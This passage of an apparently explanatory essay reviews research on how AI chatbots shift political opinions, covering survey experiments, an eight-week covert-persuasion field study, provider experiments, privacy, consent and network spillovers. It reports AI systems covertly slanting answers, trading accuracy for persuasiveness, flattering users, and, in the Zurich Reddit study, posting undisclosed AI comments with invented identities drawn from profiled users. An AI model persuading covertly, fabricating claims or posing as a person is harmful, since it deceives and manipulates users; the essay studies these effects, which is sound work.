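These numbers are not all in the same unit. Chen and colleagues asked for agreement on a five-point scale, then counted anyone who supported the position at all as 1 and everyone else as 0. A participant who moves from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" goes from 0 to 1, so a rise of 20 percentage points could come from quite small changes near the middle of the scale.

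The US election experiment is hard to compare with the others for another reason. All 2,306 participants talked to an AI that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, so there was no neutral group for comparison. The share who said they would vote for Harris ended about 3.1 percentage points higher in the pro-Harris group than in the pro-Trump group. Within the pro-Harris group, it rose by 2.1 points.

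Even so, the effects are large by the standards of political campaigning. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the first two projects, put a realistic estimate of what political advertising does to vote choice at less than one percentage point. But that compares an advertisement in real life with a chatbot in a survey. Chen and colleagues put both in the same survey. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state tuition by 13.5 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for the average chatbot. (For the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers had to borrow the advertisement's effect, 5.9 points after adjustment, from an earlier study.)

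Attitudes to a policy and choices between candidates are different outcomes, but a 13.5-point effect from a single short video is a reason for caution about applying survey results directly to an election. The comparison between treatments may generalize better than the absolute effects, as Hackenburg and colleagues argue about their own paid sample in the 707-issue study. If so, an AI conversation is about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video for someone who gives each full attention.

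Hackenburg and colleagues compared the AI with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than the AI. Coaching them on how the AI had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI match the debaters' reply length and speed, at about 50 words and a minute and a half per reply. Without those limits, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once.

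This suggests that much of the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it can supply. In the 707-issue study, instructing the AI to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than storytelling or moral appeals did. Tailoring the argument to the participant added less than half a point. But Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction to use facts and evidence made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. The pattern still matters for everyday use because ordinary assistants give long, informative answers without being told to.

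Researchers also disagree about how much the conversation itself contributes. In the 707-issue study, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but this study was smaller and could have missed a difference of this size.

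### How much remains after a month

Nearly all of the effects above come from ratings or actions in the same session as the conversation. Two of the projects also followed up with participants later. In the 707-issue study, the effect of talking to GPT-4o was about 9 points immediately and three or four points after one month, between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

Lin and colleagues contacted their US participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. The widely reported result is that about a third of the effect on candidate preference persisted. That figure comes from a regression that predicts each person's change after a month from the same person's change straight after the conversation:

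later rating − first rating = a + b × (rating after the conversation − first rating) + c × first rating.

The estimate of b was 0.34. If the researchers assumed that the effect had vanished completely among those who didn't respond, it was 0.25.

However, b can be positive even when the conversation has no lasting effect. Someone whose settled view is 45 might carelessly mark 40 the first time, then 45 after the conversation and 45 again a month later. The regression counts this as a five-point change that lasted in full, even though the conversation had no effect. Controlling for the first rating reduces this problem but does not remove it. Lin and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, but in their simulation every immediate change is an effect of the conversation.

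Comparing the randomly assigned groups at follow-up avoids the problem. By that comparison, 26% of the original effect on candidate preference remained, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They explain that the experiment had too few people to detect such a small difference. People who had talked to the pro-Harris AI were still about 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, but no difference remained in the share who said they would vote for Trump.

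The evidence that some of the effect lasts a month is good for policy issues and weaker for candidates. If Ruth's seven-point shift faded at the rate found in the 707-issue study, between two and a half and three points would remain after a month. An estimate of how a conversation affects a vote should be closer to that number than to seven.

### Whether changes in attitude predict changes in behaviour

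In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether attitude measurements predict what people will do, which matters to evaluators who have only those measurements. Participants who said they were willing to sign could go to a separate website, where they entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates from the organisation. Only those who completed every step counted as having signed.

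The AI was good at getting people to sign the petition, and it also got them to give slightly more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind it. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. In a second study, which tested eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Instructing the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points.

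These correlations are uncertain because they rest on few data points. The first study has only 15, so its correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, which rules out a strong correlation but not a moderate one. The correlation of 0.18 is based on eight data points, and its range is wider, from about −0.6 to 0.8. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which leaves little variation to predict.

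A better reason to treat the two outcomes separately is that the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who had not supported the cause, while the effects on behaviour were concentrated among people who already did. This is plausible because a strong supporter of the driving charge has little room to move up the scale but may not have planned to vote. If a conversation gets her to the polling station, the charge gains a vote but her attitude score doesn't change. Lin and colleagues found a similar split in the US election. The AI changed candidate preference mostly among the other side's supporters, and it raised the stated likelihood of voting among its own candidate's supporters by two to three points out of 100. However, the study did not measure real behaviour such as turnout, as one of *Nature*'s referees pointed out in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI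 Dialogues* (2025).

In the experiments with human persuaders, the results for attitudes and behaviour did agree. AI beat people at changing opinions, and in the last experiment it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. The canvassers had to type, so this result does not show which would raise more if the canvassers spoke to people at their doors. Attitude experiments may therefore be a fair guide to large differences, such as AI against humans, and a poor guide to which prompt or model will get more people to act. Signing a petition and giving away part of a bonus also take little time or effort, so these experiments do not show that a ten-minute conversation can change a habit that is hard to break.

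### Ordinary and subtly slanted assistants

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to normal chatbot use. They asked 1,147 UK residents to research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy). Some participants used a chatbot and the others used a search engine. The two topics each participant did not research served as an additional comparison.

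Researching a topic made people believe true statements about it more and false ones less. On a seven-point scale, the gap between belief in true and false statements widened by 0.26 points more for researched topics than for the others. The difference between using a chatbot and using a search engine was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Political views also became more progressive, by almost the same amount with both tools.

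The chatbots changed participants' minds, but searching would have changed them about as much. Comparing chatbots with search is the right way to learn what happens as people switch from search to chatbots. The comparison is less informative about the present, because search engines now include AI summaries and chatbots now search the web, whereas the chatbots in this study mostly did not.

In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to persuade users or to flatter them by supporting what they already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to how well informed people became. This does not necessarily contradict the persuasion experiments, because the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side. If it moved half of the participants towards a false statement and half away from it, the average would barely change and the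 analysis could miss the effect.

Slanted suggestions can also affect people as they write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports on 2,582 people who wrote about public issues with an AI that offered to complete their sentences. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and whether felons should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The suggestions favoured one side, and a survey afterwards found that the writers' attitudes had moved towards it. The same suggestions had less influence when people only read them as plain text, so part of the effect seems to come from working someone else's view into one's own sentences.

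Most of the writers did not notice the slant or their own change of mind. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "we told people before, and after, to be careful" and "nothing helped". A survey that asks people whether an assistant has influenced them will therefore miss much of the influence. The experiments also do not track what people later share with others.

### Deliberative polls as a standard

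DeliberationBench, by Hewitt and colleagues, measures the influence of ordinary conversations with AI and tries to judge whether it is good or bad. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six widely used models and one of 12 topics. Three quarters discussed the topic with a model that had not been told to persuade them, and the rest talked about travel. The discussions shifted opinions significantly more than the travel chats did, but less than conversations in studies where the AI tries to persuade. The six models had very similar effects.

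To judge these changes, Hewitt and colleagues used deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. The change in their answers shows roughly how public opinion would shift if people had time to consider the issues. Four such polls, held between 2019 and 2023, covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and AI chatbots. Participants in the new experiment rated the same proposals.

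On average, discussing proposals with an AI moved people's opinions in directions similar to those in the deliberative polls. The travel group showed no such pattern, so chatting with an AI can't by itself explain it. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a first indication that the models' influence is broadly desirable.

The benchmark is appealing because people who disagree about taxes might still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to form an opinion about them. But it compares only the opinions people end up with, not how they formed them. An assistant that invented a figure about bus revenue could score well if it moved a city's residents in the same direction as an assembly that had heard accurate evidence. This worry is realistic because, in the 707-issue study, the instruction that made a newer version of GPT-4o most persuasive also cut the share of accurate claims from 78%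 to 62%. Conversely, an assistant could score badly for giving people good reasons that the poll's experts had overlooked. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar results don't imply a similar process, and advise against training models to match the polls.

A correlation across 65 proposals can also hide a large bias on one of them. An assistant that agreed with the polls on 64 proposals but pushed people strongly in the opposite direction on a tax reform would still have a high overall correlation. The comparison assumes that the polls are a good standard, which depends on who wrote the briefing materials and chose the experts.

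The conversations also differed from deliberation in that they did not bring opinions closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions had fallen by 0.13 in the polls, but it rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations. That rise was not clearly different from the one in the travel group. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink in the conversations. This may be because a person talking to an assistant never has to listen to someone from the other party.

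### Whom the estimates describe

All of these experiments estimate the effect of a conversation on people who agreed to talk and kept talking. Random assignment ensures a fair comparison within that group, but people agree to talk before they are assigned and decide whether to keep talking afterwards.

Signing up, the first step, can't bias the comparison, because everyone in both groups has done it, but it limits whom the result applies to. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their UK sample to match the census on age, sex and education and got nearly the same results. This is only partly reassuring, because the census doesn't record how willing people are to discuss politics with a machine, and the advertising studies showed that a lot can depend on an unrecorded trait.

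The second step, staying to the end, can bias the comparison itself. Suppose 100 people enter each group, half of them opponents who rate the driving charge at 30 and half supporters who rate it at 70, and the conversation changes nobody's mind. Ten opponents in the conversation group get annoyed and close the window. The remaining 90 average 52.2 and the control group averages 50, which looks like an effect of 2.2 points, about as large as the one in the US election experiment. Here the first ratings would reveal the mistake, because nobody who stayed changed their rating. They would not help if the AI would have made the ten who left more opposed to the charge had they stayed.

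Careful studies check whether more people drop out of one group than the other. Of the 2,457 people who completed the first questions in the US election experiment, 151 did not finish, and Lin and colleagues found no sign that more people dropped out with one AI than with the other. But both groups in that experiment had a political conversation, and the risk of uneven dropout is greater when the control group only has to watch a video.

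### Reasons to expect different effects outside the survey

Paying people to take part makes them more attentive. In the 707-issue study, participants could collect their fee after two turns (a turn is a message and a reply) but averaged seven. Hackenburg and colleagues see this as a sign that participants were interested. That may be so, but the participants had already sat down to do a survey. The researchers say it is unclear whether people would sustain such demanding discussions without being asked, and only field experiments can settle that.

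Participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone who rates a statement, hears an AI argue for it for nine minutes and then rates it again can easily guess the purpose of the study. Giving the control group a neutral chat doesn't solve this, because those participants have nothing to guess. Two findings suggest that wanting to please the researcher doesn't explain the whole effect. Part of it remained a month later, when participants had less reason to please anyone, and people who used the slanted writing assistant changed their views even though most had not noticed any slant. Neither finding shows how much of an immediate 10-point effect is real, and some of what disappears within a month may never have been a change of opinion.

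People are harder to persuade when they already hold strong views. The same research team found an effect of 2 to 3 points on the choice between two very famous candidates and more than 10 points on a ballot measure about psychedelics. People who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Many of the 707 issues were probably new to the people who discussed them, so the average effect across them will overstate what an assistant could do in a presidential election. It may be about right for a local referendum on a driving charge, at least early in the campaign.

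In most of these experiments, nobody replies to the AI before the participant answers the final question, whereas opponents would reply later in a campaign, and Ruth's relatives would have too. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested one kind of competing message. They had ChatGPT try to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, and warned some of them beforehand that the model was biased against their party. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The strongest warning reduced this drop by 28%, to 0.86 points, and made participants argue back more.

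The true reduction may be somewhat larger. The researchers chose people who had expressed a misconception, and everyone in the experiment talked to the AI about it. Some of them would have given a milder answer the second time anyway. If that accounts for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the conversation caused the other 1.0 and the warning removed 34% of it. A warning is also weaker than the opposition in a real campaign, where someone would argue for the other side, possibly with their own AI.

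## Field experiments in everyday use

Ruth asked an assistant about the driving charge because she wanted to know what it would cost her, whereas participants in assigned conversations discuss it because a researcher picked the topic. Experiments with assigned conversations can measure the effect of a conversation, but not how often people have one unprompted. Field experiments can measure both because participants encounter the treatment in their everyday lives.

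### Receiving a message and accepting it

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. People first have to receive a message, and only then can they accept or reject it. For a whole population, this means

average effect = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it.

An assigned conversation sets the share close to 1, but in ordinary use it can be far lower.

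Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, put a price on both steps. In one of their surveys, a chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points five weeks later. Outside a survey, a campaign has to pay for people's attention, so the researchers calculated

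cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / effect on that person.

Campaign practitioners told the researchers that a thousand views of a YouTube ad cost about $50, or 5 cents each. People watch ads less attentively than videos in a survey, so the researchers cut the five-point effect to 1% of its size, or 0.0005 votes per view. That gives a cost of $100 per persuaded voter. To estimate the cost of a conversation, they advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms. They spent $199.74 on ads and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message, so each conversation cost $3.68 including computing. Assuming a five-point effect, that is $74 per persuaded voter. Paying people $1 to talk lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific lowered it to $48.

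The chatbot comes out cheaper only because Chen and colleagues assumed that a real ad would keep 1% of the survey effect, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median estimate, 14%, would put the ad at about $7 per persuaded voter, between seven and ten times cheaper than the chatbot. They didn't discount the chatbot's effect at all, which they acknowledge may overstate it.

Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid version of the ad, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The share of people willing to discuss politics with an AI could be higher, because most people scroll past most ads, including ones that offer a dollar.

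Campaigns that used chatbots in the 2026 US midterm elections had similar trouble getting replies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites an example from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Only 1.7% of the voters whom one campaign targeted with chatbot text messages responded, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters targeted. An hour is a strict test, since most assigned conversations last 5 to 15 minutes. Some voters may dislike the method itself. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and the UK to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot contacting them, and reports a penalty both for using AI and for trying to persuade.

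Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in studies doesn't translate into persuasion in the real world, because studies don't have to compete for people's attention. This seems right for campaigns, but an assistant doesn't have to compete for attention either, since Ruth opened the app herself. The limit on its influence is whether the driving charge ever comes up, and we can't learn that from response rates to campaign texts.

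### The eight-week experiment

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both steps together in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group had a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group had the same kind of chatbot without the covert arguments. The third group had the same chatbot as the second, followed by a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

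Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. On Ruth's scale for the driving charge, with an SD of 25, they would be 0.85 and 9 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Their design supports this better than a comparison between separate studies would, because they measured both effects on the same policy and with people from the same sample. Differences in topic or recruitment therefore can't explain the tenfold gap.

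The small effect is much less certain than the gap. If the groups were equal in size and nobody dropped out, each had about 1,053 people. If people's earlier answers also explained half the variation in their later ones, a 95% confidence interval around 0.034 would run from about −0.03 to 0.09. The true effect could then be zero or nearly three times the estimate. Even an effect of 0.09 would be only about a quarter of the effect of the open conversation.

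### Rare exposure or weak exposure

An average effect of 0.034 SD could mean that the policy rarely came up but the chatbot was persuasive when it did, or that the policy came up in nearly everyone's conversations and the covert arguments did very little. Dividing the average effect by the share of people exposed gives the average effect on those people in each case.

| Share of the group who ever discussed the policy with the chatbot | Average effect on each of them |
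|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 SD |
| 50% | 0.068 SD |
| 25% | 0.136 SD |
| 9.4% | 0.36 SD |
| 5% | 0.68 SD |

If about one person in eleven discussed the policy, the covert arguments were as effective as the open conversation. The last row is hard to believe because it would make a passing remark nearly twice as persuasive as a conversation devoted to the subject.

Fading complicates this because arguments spread evenly over eight weeks are on average four weeks old by the end. In the 707-issue study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the effect of the covert arguments started at 0.36 SD and faded at that rate, 0.144 SD would remain, and about 24% of the group would need to have discussed the policy to produce an average effect of 0.034 SD.

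The explanations lead to different predictions for a referendum campaign, when five times as many people might ask their assistant about the question on the ballot. If few people in the eight-week experiment discussed the policy with their assistant, but those who did were strongly influenced, the average effect could rise about fivefold during a campaign, to 0.17 SD. If everyone had already discussed the policy and barely changed their views, a campaign would increase the effect very little.

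Some evidence suggests that an AI can persuade people without trying to. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points when the AI was not instructed to persuade but could still offer relevant facts and counterarguments. That reduction was not detectably smaller than when the AI tried to persuade. But those conversations were entirely about the conspiracy theory, whereas Ruth got one remark about buses in an answer about the cost of commuting, which may well have a weaker effect.

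Researchers can use a chatbot's logs to separate the two explanations without reintroducing selection bias. The slanted chatbot behaves just like the unmodified one until it first argues its case, so the same sorts of people should raise the policy with either. Researchers can then compare final attitudes between the two groups, including only people who raised the policy. Analysts in the advertising studies had to guess which unexposed people resembled the exposed ones, but here researchers can identify them from the unmodified chatbot's logs.

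This comparison works only for the first mention of the topic. After that, people irritated by the slanted chatbot might avoid the subject, so comparing those who discussed it five times would be misleading. The comparison also leaves out most of the sample. If one person in ten raised the policy, about 105 people would remain in each group, too few to reliably detect even an effect as large as that of the open conversation.

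### What the eight weeks leave open

The experiment covered one economic policy, and the effects of assigned conversations have varied widely by topic. Participants also used a chatbot the researchers had built. If they still asked their usual assistant most of their questions, the custom chatbot had fewer chances to influence them than ChatGPT or Gemini would have.

The chatbot argued against whatever each user already believed. Like the moderating assistant in the earlier example, it would tend to bring opinions closer together without moving the average opinion in an evenly split city. A real assistant with a slant would probably favour the same side with all its users, so it would agree with many of them.

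That might have less effect than arguing against them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but showed no sign of making them more confident. If attitudes to the driving charge behave the same way, an assistant that favoured it would weaken opponents' views and leave supporters' views unchanged. In an evenly split city, the average effect would be half the effect on opponents. By this reasoning, the eight-week experiment tested covert persuasion under fairly favourable conditions, which makes the small result more reassuring.

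The experiment did not measure spillovers to people like Paul, though.

### Randomizing access

Researchers can change who has an assistant instead of what it says. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The control group also had to stop for a day, so everyone who signed up had agreed to give up AI, and the two groups should differ only in how long they went without it.

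The outcomes were loneliness and social contact, not political opinion. People who stopped using AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, and the difference was still there two weeks after they went back to it. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some wrote that they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to an AI.

The same design could measure how assistants affect opinions. Researchers would survey users about the driving charge, ask a random half to give up their assistants for the last two weeks of the campaign, and survey everyone again. But the social effects that Zhao and colleagues found show that the result would be hard to interpret. Without her assistant, Ruth might ask a colleague, who might be a keen driver, what the charge would cost. The experiment would then compare the assistant's influence with the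 colleague's. That is the right comparison for measuring how having assistants affects public opinion, but not for judging whether the assistant's answers are slanted.

A two-week break from an assistant also can't undo the effects of two years of use. If a user changed her mind about immigration last spring after many conversations with an assistant, she will still hold the new opinion when she joins the group that gives up AI. The design measures the effect of recent use, so it will miss any influence that built up slowly and lasted.

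Sample size is also a problem. An experiment with 625 people can reliably detect effects down to about 0.22 SD, or 0.16 SD if earlier answers explain half the variation. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 84.4% of people named productivity as their most frequent use of AI. If only one user in twenty discusses the charge, the average effect of access will be far smaller than 0.16 SD.

### Randomizing encouragement

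Researchers can't force anyone to ask an assistant about politics, and many people would refuse to give theirs up. Researchers can instead send a random half of a sample a message suggesting that they ask an assistant about the driving charge before voting. People then use their own assistant, ask their own questions and stop when they like, which is closer to ordinary use than using a chat window in a survey.

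Suppose 30% of the people who get the message discuss the charge with an assistant, and 10% of the others do so anyway. After the campaign, the group that got the message is 1.4 points more favourable on average. The message caused an extra 20% of the group to have the conversation, so the effect on those people is

1.4 / (0.30 − 0.10) = 7 points.

This is like the calculation for the shoe ad, except that some people in the control group are also exposed. It assumes that the message didn't put off anyone who would otherwise have asked an assistant, and that it affects opinions only through the conversation. The second assumption is less likely to hold, because a reminder that a referendum is coming may also lead people to read the news or argue with their relatives. Researchers can reduce this problem by sending the control group a reminder that mentions the referendum but not AI.

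The seven-point effect also applies only to people who followed the suggestion. Someone who needed a prompt may be less interested in politics than Ruth, who asked without one, and people who know less about politics have been easier to persuade. Dividing by a small difference in use also magnifies chance errors. If the suggestion changes use by 20 percentage points, the experiment needs 5,000 people per group to detect the seven-point effect. It would need only 200 per group if everyone in one group had the conversation and nobody in the other did.

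### A provider's experiment on its own users

A provider decides which version of its model answers each user, so it can run a much larger experiment without asking anyone to change their habits. It might give one group its current model and another group a version trained to give the main arguments on both sides whenever a user asks about a policy. The effects of anything both groups see cancel out, as in a lift study of ads in ChatGPT.

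The provider then randomly assigns each account, rather than each conversation, to one of the two versions for the whole experiment. Opinions can change over several conversations, and someone who got a different version each day would belong to neither group. Before the experiment starts, the provider publishes the topics, survey questions and planned analysis, because a company that can choose among results afterwards has a reason to choose the flattering ones.

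An outside polling firm should survey both groups before and after, with identical invitations. Asking about several policies keeps people from guessing which one the study is about. The firm also has to check whether one group answers the survey more often than the other.

Studies can detect more of an AI's influence if they ask about behaviour as well as opinions. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned some of them to talk with an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally advised them to cut back. The advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. But it hardly changed how well they understood economic concepts or how uncertain they were, so a survey about understanding alone would have missed most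 of the conversation's effect.

A large provider has enough users to run this experiment. Suppose that one user in twenty discusses the charge, and that the two versions would leave those users 3.5 points apart. Comparing everyone as assigned would take about 320,000 survey responses per group. If the provider marks the accounts whose users raised the charge and compares only those, it needs 800 such users in each group, which takes about 16,000 responses per group. If 5% of the people invited answer, the provider has to invite 320,000 people per group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's weekly users.

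### Joining survey answers to usage records

The simplest comparison requires almost no data about what people do, and no one has to look at their conversations. The polling firm only needs to know which version of the assistant each respondent had, which the provider can indicate by putting the letter A or B in the survey link.

Comparing only the users who raised the charge requires linking their survey answers to their usage. The provider can create a random code for each invited account and put it in the survey link. The polling firm stores the answers under that code, without a name or email address. The provider makes a separate table that lists, for each code, the version and whether the user raised the charge. The table contains no text from the conversations.

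An independent organisation then joins the two tables, calculates the averages and deletes the codes. The provider never sees anyone's survey answers, and the polling firm never learns who asked about the charge. The independent organisation sees both but doesn't know whose they are. If the provider got the joined table, it could use the codes to link survey answers to accounts, so a contract and an outside audit have to prevent that.

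Even averages can give someone away. If one published average covers 50 people and another covers 49 of the same people, anyone can work out the last person's answer. The organisation can prevent this by adding a little random noise to every average, a technique called differential privacy. On a scale from 0 to 100, changing one person's answer can change the average of n people by at most 100/n points. The noise therefore needs a typical size of about

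100 / (n × ε),

where ε sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε protects people more. With ε = 1, an average over 800 people needs noise of about 0.1 points, which is small compared with the 3.5-point difference the experiment is looking for. An average over 50 people needs about 2 points, which could hide the difference. Publishing more averages from the same data requires more noise in each of them, so the organisation should decide in advance which ones it needs.

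The company would still be unable to read some conversations. In a mode such as Meta's Incognito Chat, it could compare two versions but couldn't identify which users had raised the charge.

Companies already run randomized comparisons like this to measure sales. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes field experiments with Javo, an AI sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Across 85 shopping sites, revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with the agent than without one. In another comparison, Javo converted engaged visitors into buyers at a 21.6% higher rate than a leading general-purpose model with the same interface, tools and instructions. The paper appears to come from the agent's vendor, which has an interest in these results, but the design can separate the effect of having an agent from the effect of using one model instead of another. To measure effects on political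 opinions, a provider would mainly have to add a survey.

### Consent and what it does to the measurement

Unlike people in a survey experiment, people in a field experiment may not know that they are taking part in research. Researchers may prefer not to tell them, because people who know may behave differently.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that more than 30 accounts posted 1,532 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them. To tailor some comments, the researchers used AI to guess users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The AI claimed an identity or personal experience in 43% of the comments.

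The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators made it public in April. Users and moderators objected that nobody had agreed to take part, that the accounts had hidden the use of AI and invented identities, and that the researchers had profiled people without permission. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. Jaidka and Ahmed's abstract says the experiment was halted after the backlash, but by the dates they give, it had already ended.

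It also left little usable evidence about persuasion. The preprint is no longer available, and the published archive of comments doesn't show which ones drew on users' personal details, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the profiling made the comments more persuasive.

If the researchers had been honest with participants, any loss of persuasive effect would have depended on what they disclosed. Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to make little difference. In the tuition experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, a chatbot that said it was an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. *Just the Facts* found no detectable loss when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them. Warning people that the AI is biased against their own party weakens the effect more, by 28% in the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison.

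Disclosure can also change who receives the message. People who know the study is about the driving charge may start asking the assistant about it, from curiosity or to catch it out. More people would then hear the arguments, but a smaller share of them would be persuaded, so the measured effect could be too high or too low.

Researchers can ask for consent without revealing the topic. They can tell people that each person will use one of several versions of an assistant for eight weeks, that some versions may influence their opinions, and that they will learn the details at the end. People can then decide whether to join, and can withdraw their data after learning the details. This limits the results to people who accept those terms, but it doesn't bias the comparison between the groups.

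In principle, researchers could measure the effect of disclosure by telling a randomly chosen part of the sample everything at the start. This is practical for an openly persuasive conversation, where detecting a 28% reduction in an effect of 0.36 SD would take about 1,500 people in each group. Detecting the same percentage reduction in a covert influence as small as 0.034 SD would take about 170,000 per group.

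Consent matters most when a provider deliberately slants one of the versions for the experiment. Some users will then get worse answers than they otherwise would have, and they should have the chance to decline. If the provider compares two versions it would be willing to release to everyone, users are exposed only to what they might have encountered anyway.

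## Estimating the total effect when the social network is unknown

Researchers can randomly choose who gets an assistant, but they can't stop those people from talking to the comparison group. An ordinary experiment therefore misestimates the effect of giving the assistant to a whole city.

### How spillovers mislead an ordinary experiment

Suppose an assistant moves each of its users 2 points towards supporting the driving charge. Every resident, whether or not they use it, also moves by 3 points times the share of their contacts who use it. If everyone in the city uses the assistant, each resident moves 2 + 3 = 5 points. If nobody uses it, nobody moves, so the total effect is 5 points.

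Researchers now give the assistant to a random half of the residents. On average, half of each person's contacts have it, which raises opinion in both groups by 1.5 points. Users end up 3.5 points higher and non-users 1.5 points higher, so the estimated effect is 2 points. The non-users were meant to show what opinion would be without the assistant, but their opinions shifted too, so subtracting their average removes the whole spillover.

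Treating fewer people doesn't help. If only 1% of residents get the assistant, the groups average 2.03 and 0.03, and the difference is still 2.

The error is in the opposite direction when spillovers oppose the direct effect, for example because relatives resent being lectured, as Ruth's uncle did. In the table, the direct effect stays at 2 points, half the city has the assistant, and the spillover varies.

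| Spillover if all of a person's contacts use the assistant | Average change, users | Average change, non-users | Difference between the groups | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| −3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 | −1 |

In the last row, the assistant seems to increase support for the charge, but giving it to everyone would slightly reduce support across the city. The size of the error depends on how strong the spillovers are. *Estimating Total Effects in Bipartite Experiments with Spillovers and Partial Eligibility* (Tan, Bayati and colleagues, 2025) simulated a ride-sharing market with positive spillovers and found that ignoring the spillovers made the estimates 15% to 20% too low.

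Spillovers can travel through messages or through changed behaviour. Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025), in *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*, give the example of an advertisement for designer clothes. A teenager may share the ad with a friend, or may buy the clothes and wear them around a friend who admires them without knowing about the ad. Bhadra and Schweinberger use "contagion" for influence that passes through someone's changed behaviour or opinion.

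Contagion can spread beyond a user's own contacts. Once Ruth has persuaded Paul, he may argue for the charge at work, and his colleagues may argue for it at home. Suppose the assistant again moves its users by 2 points, but each person's total shift from their starting opinion now also includes 0.6 times the average shift among their contacts as of the previous week. If everyone has the assistant, the average shift is 2 points in the first week, 3.2 in the second and 3.92 in the third, and it approaches 5. If half the city has it and people have many contacts, users again settle at about 3.5 and non-users at about 1.5. Researchers couldn't distinguish this city from the earlier one with a single survey at the end, even though the effect here takes weeks to build up and reaches people who don't know any users.

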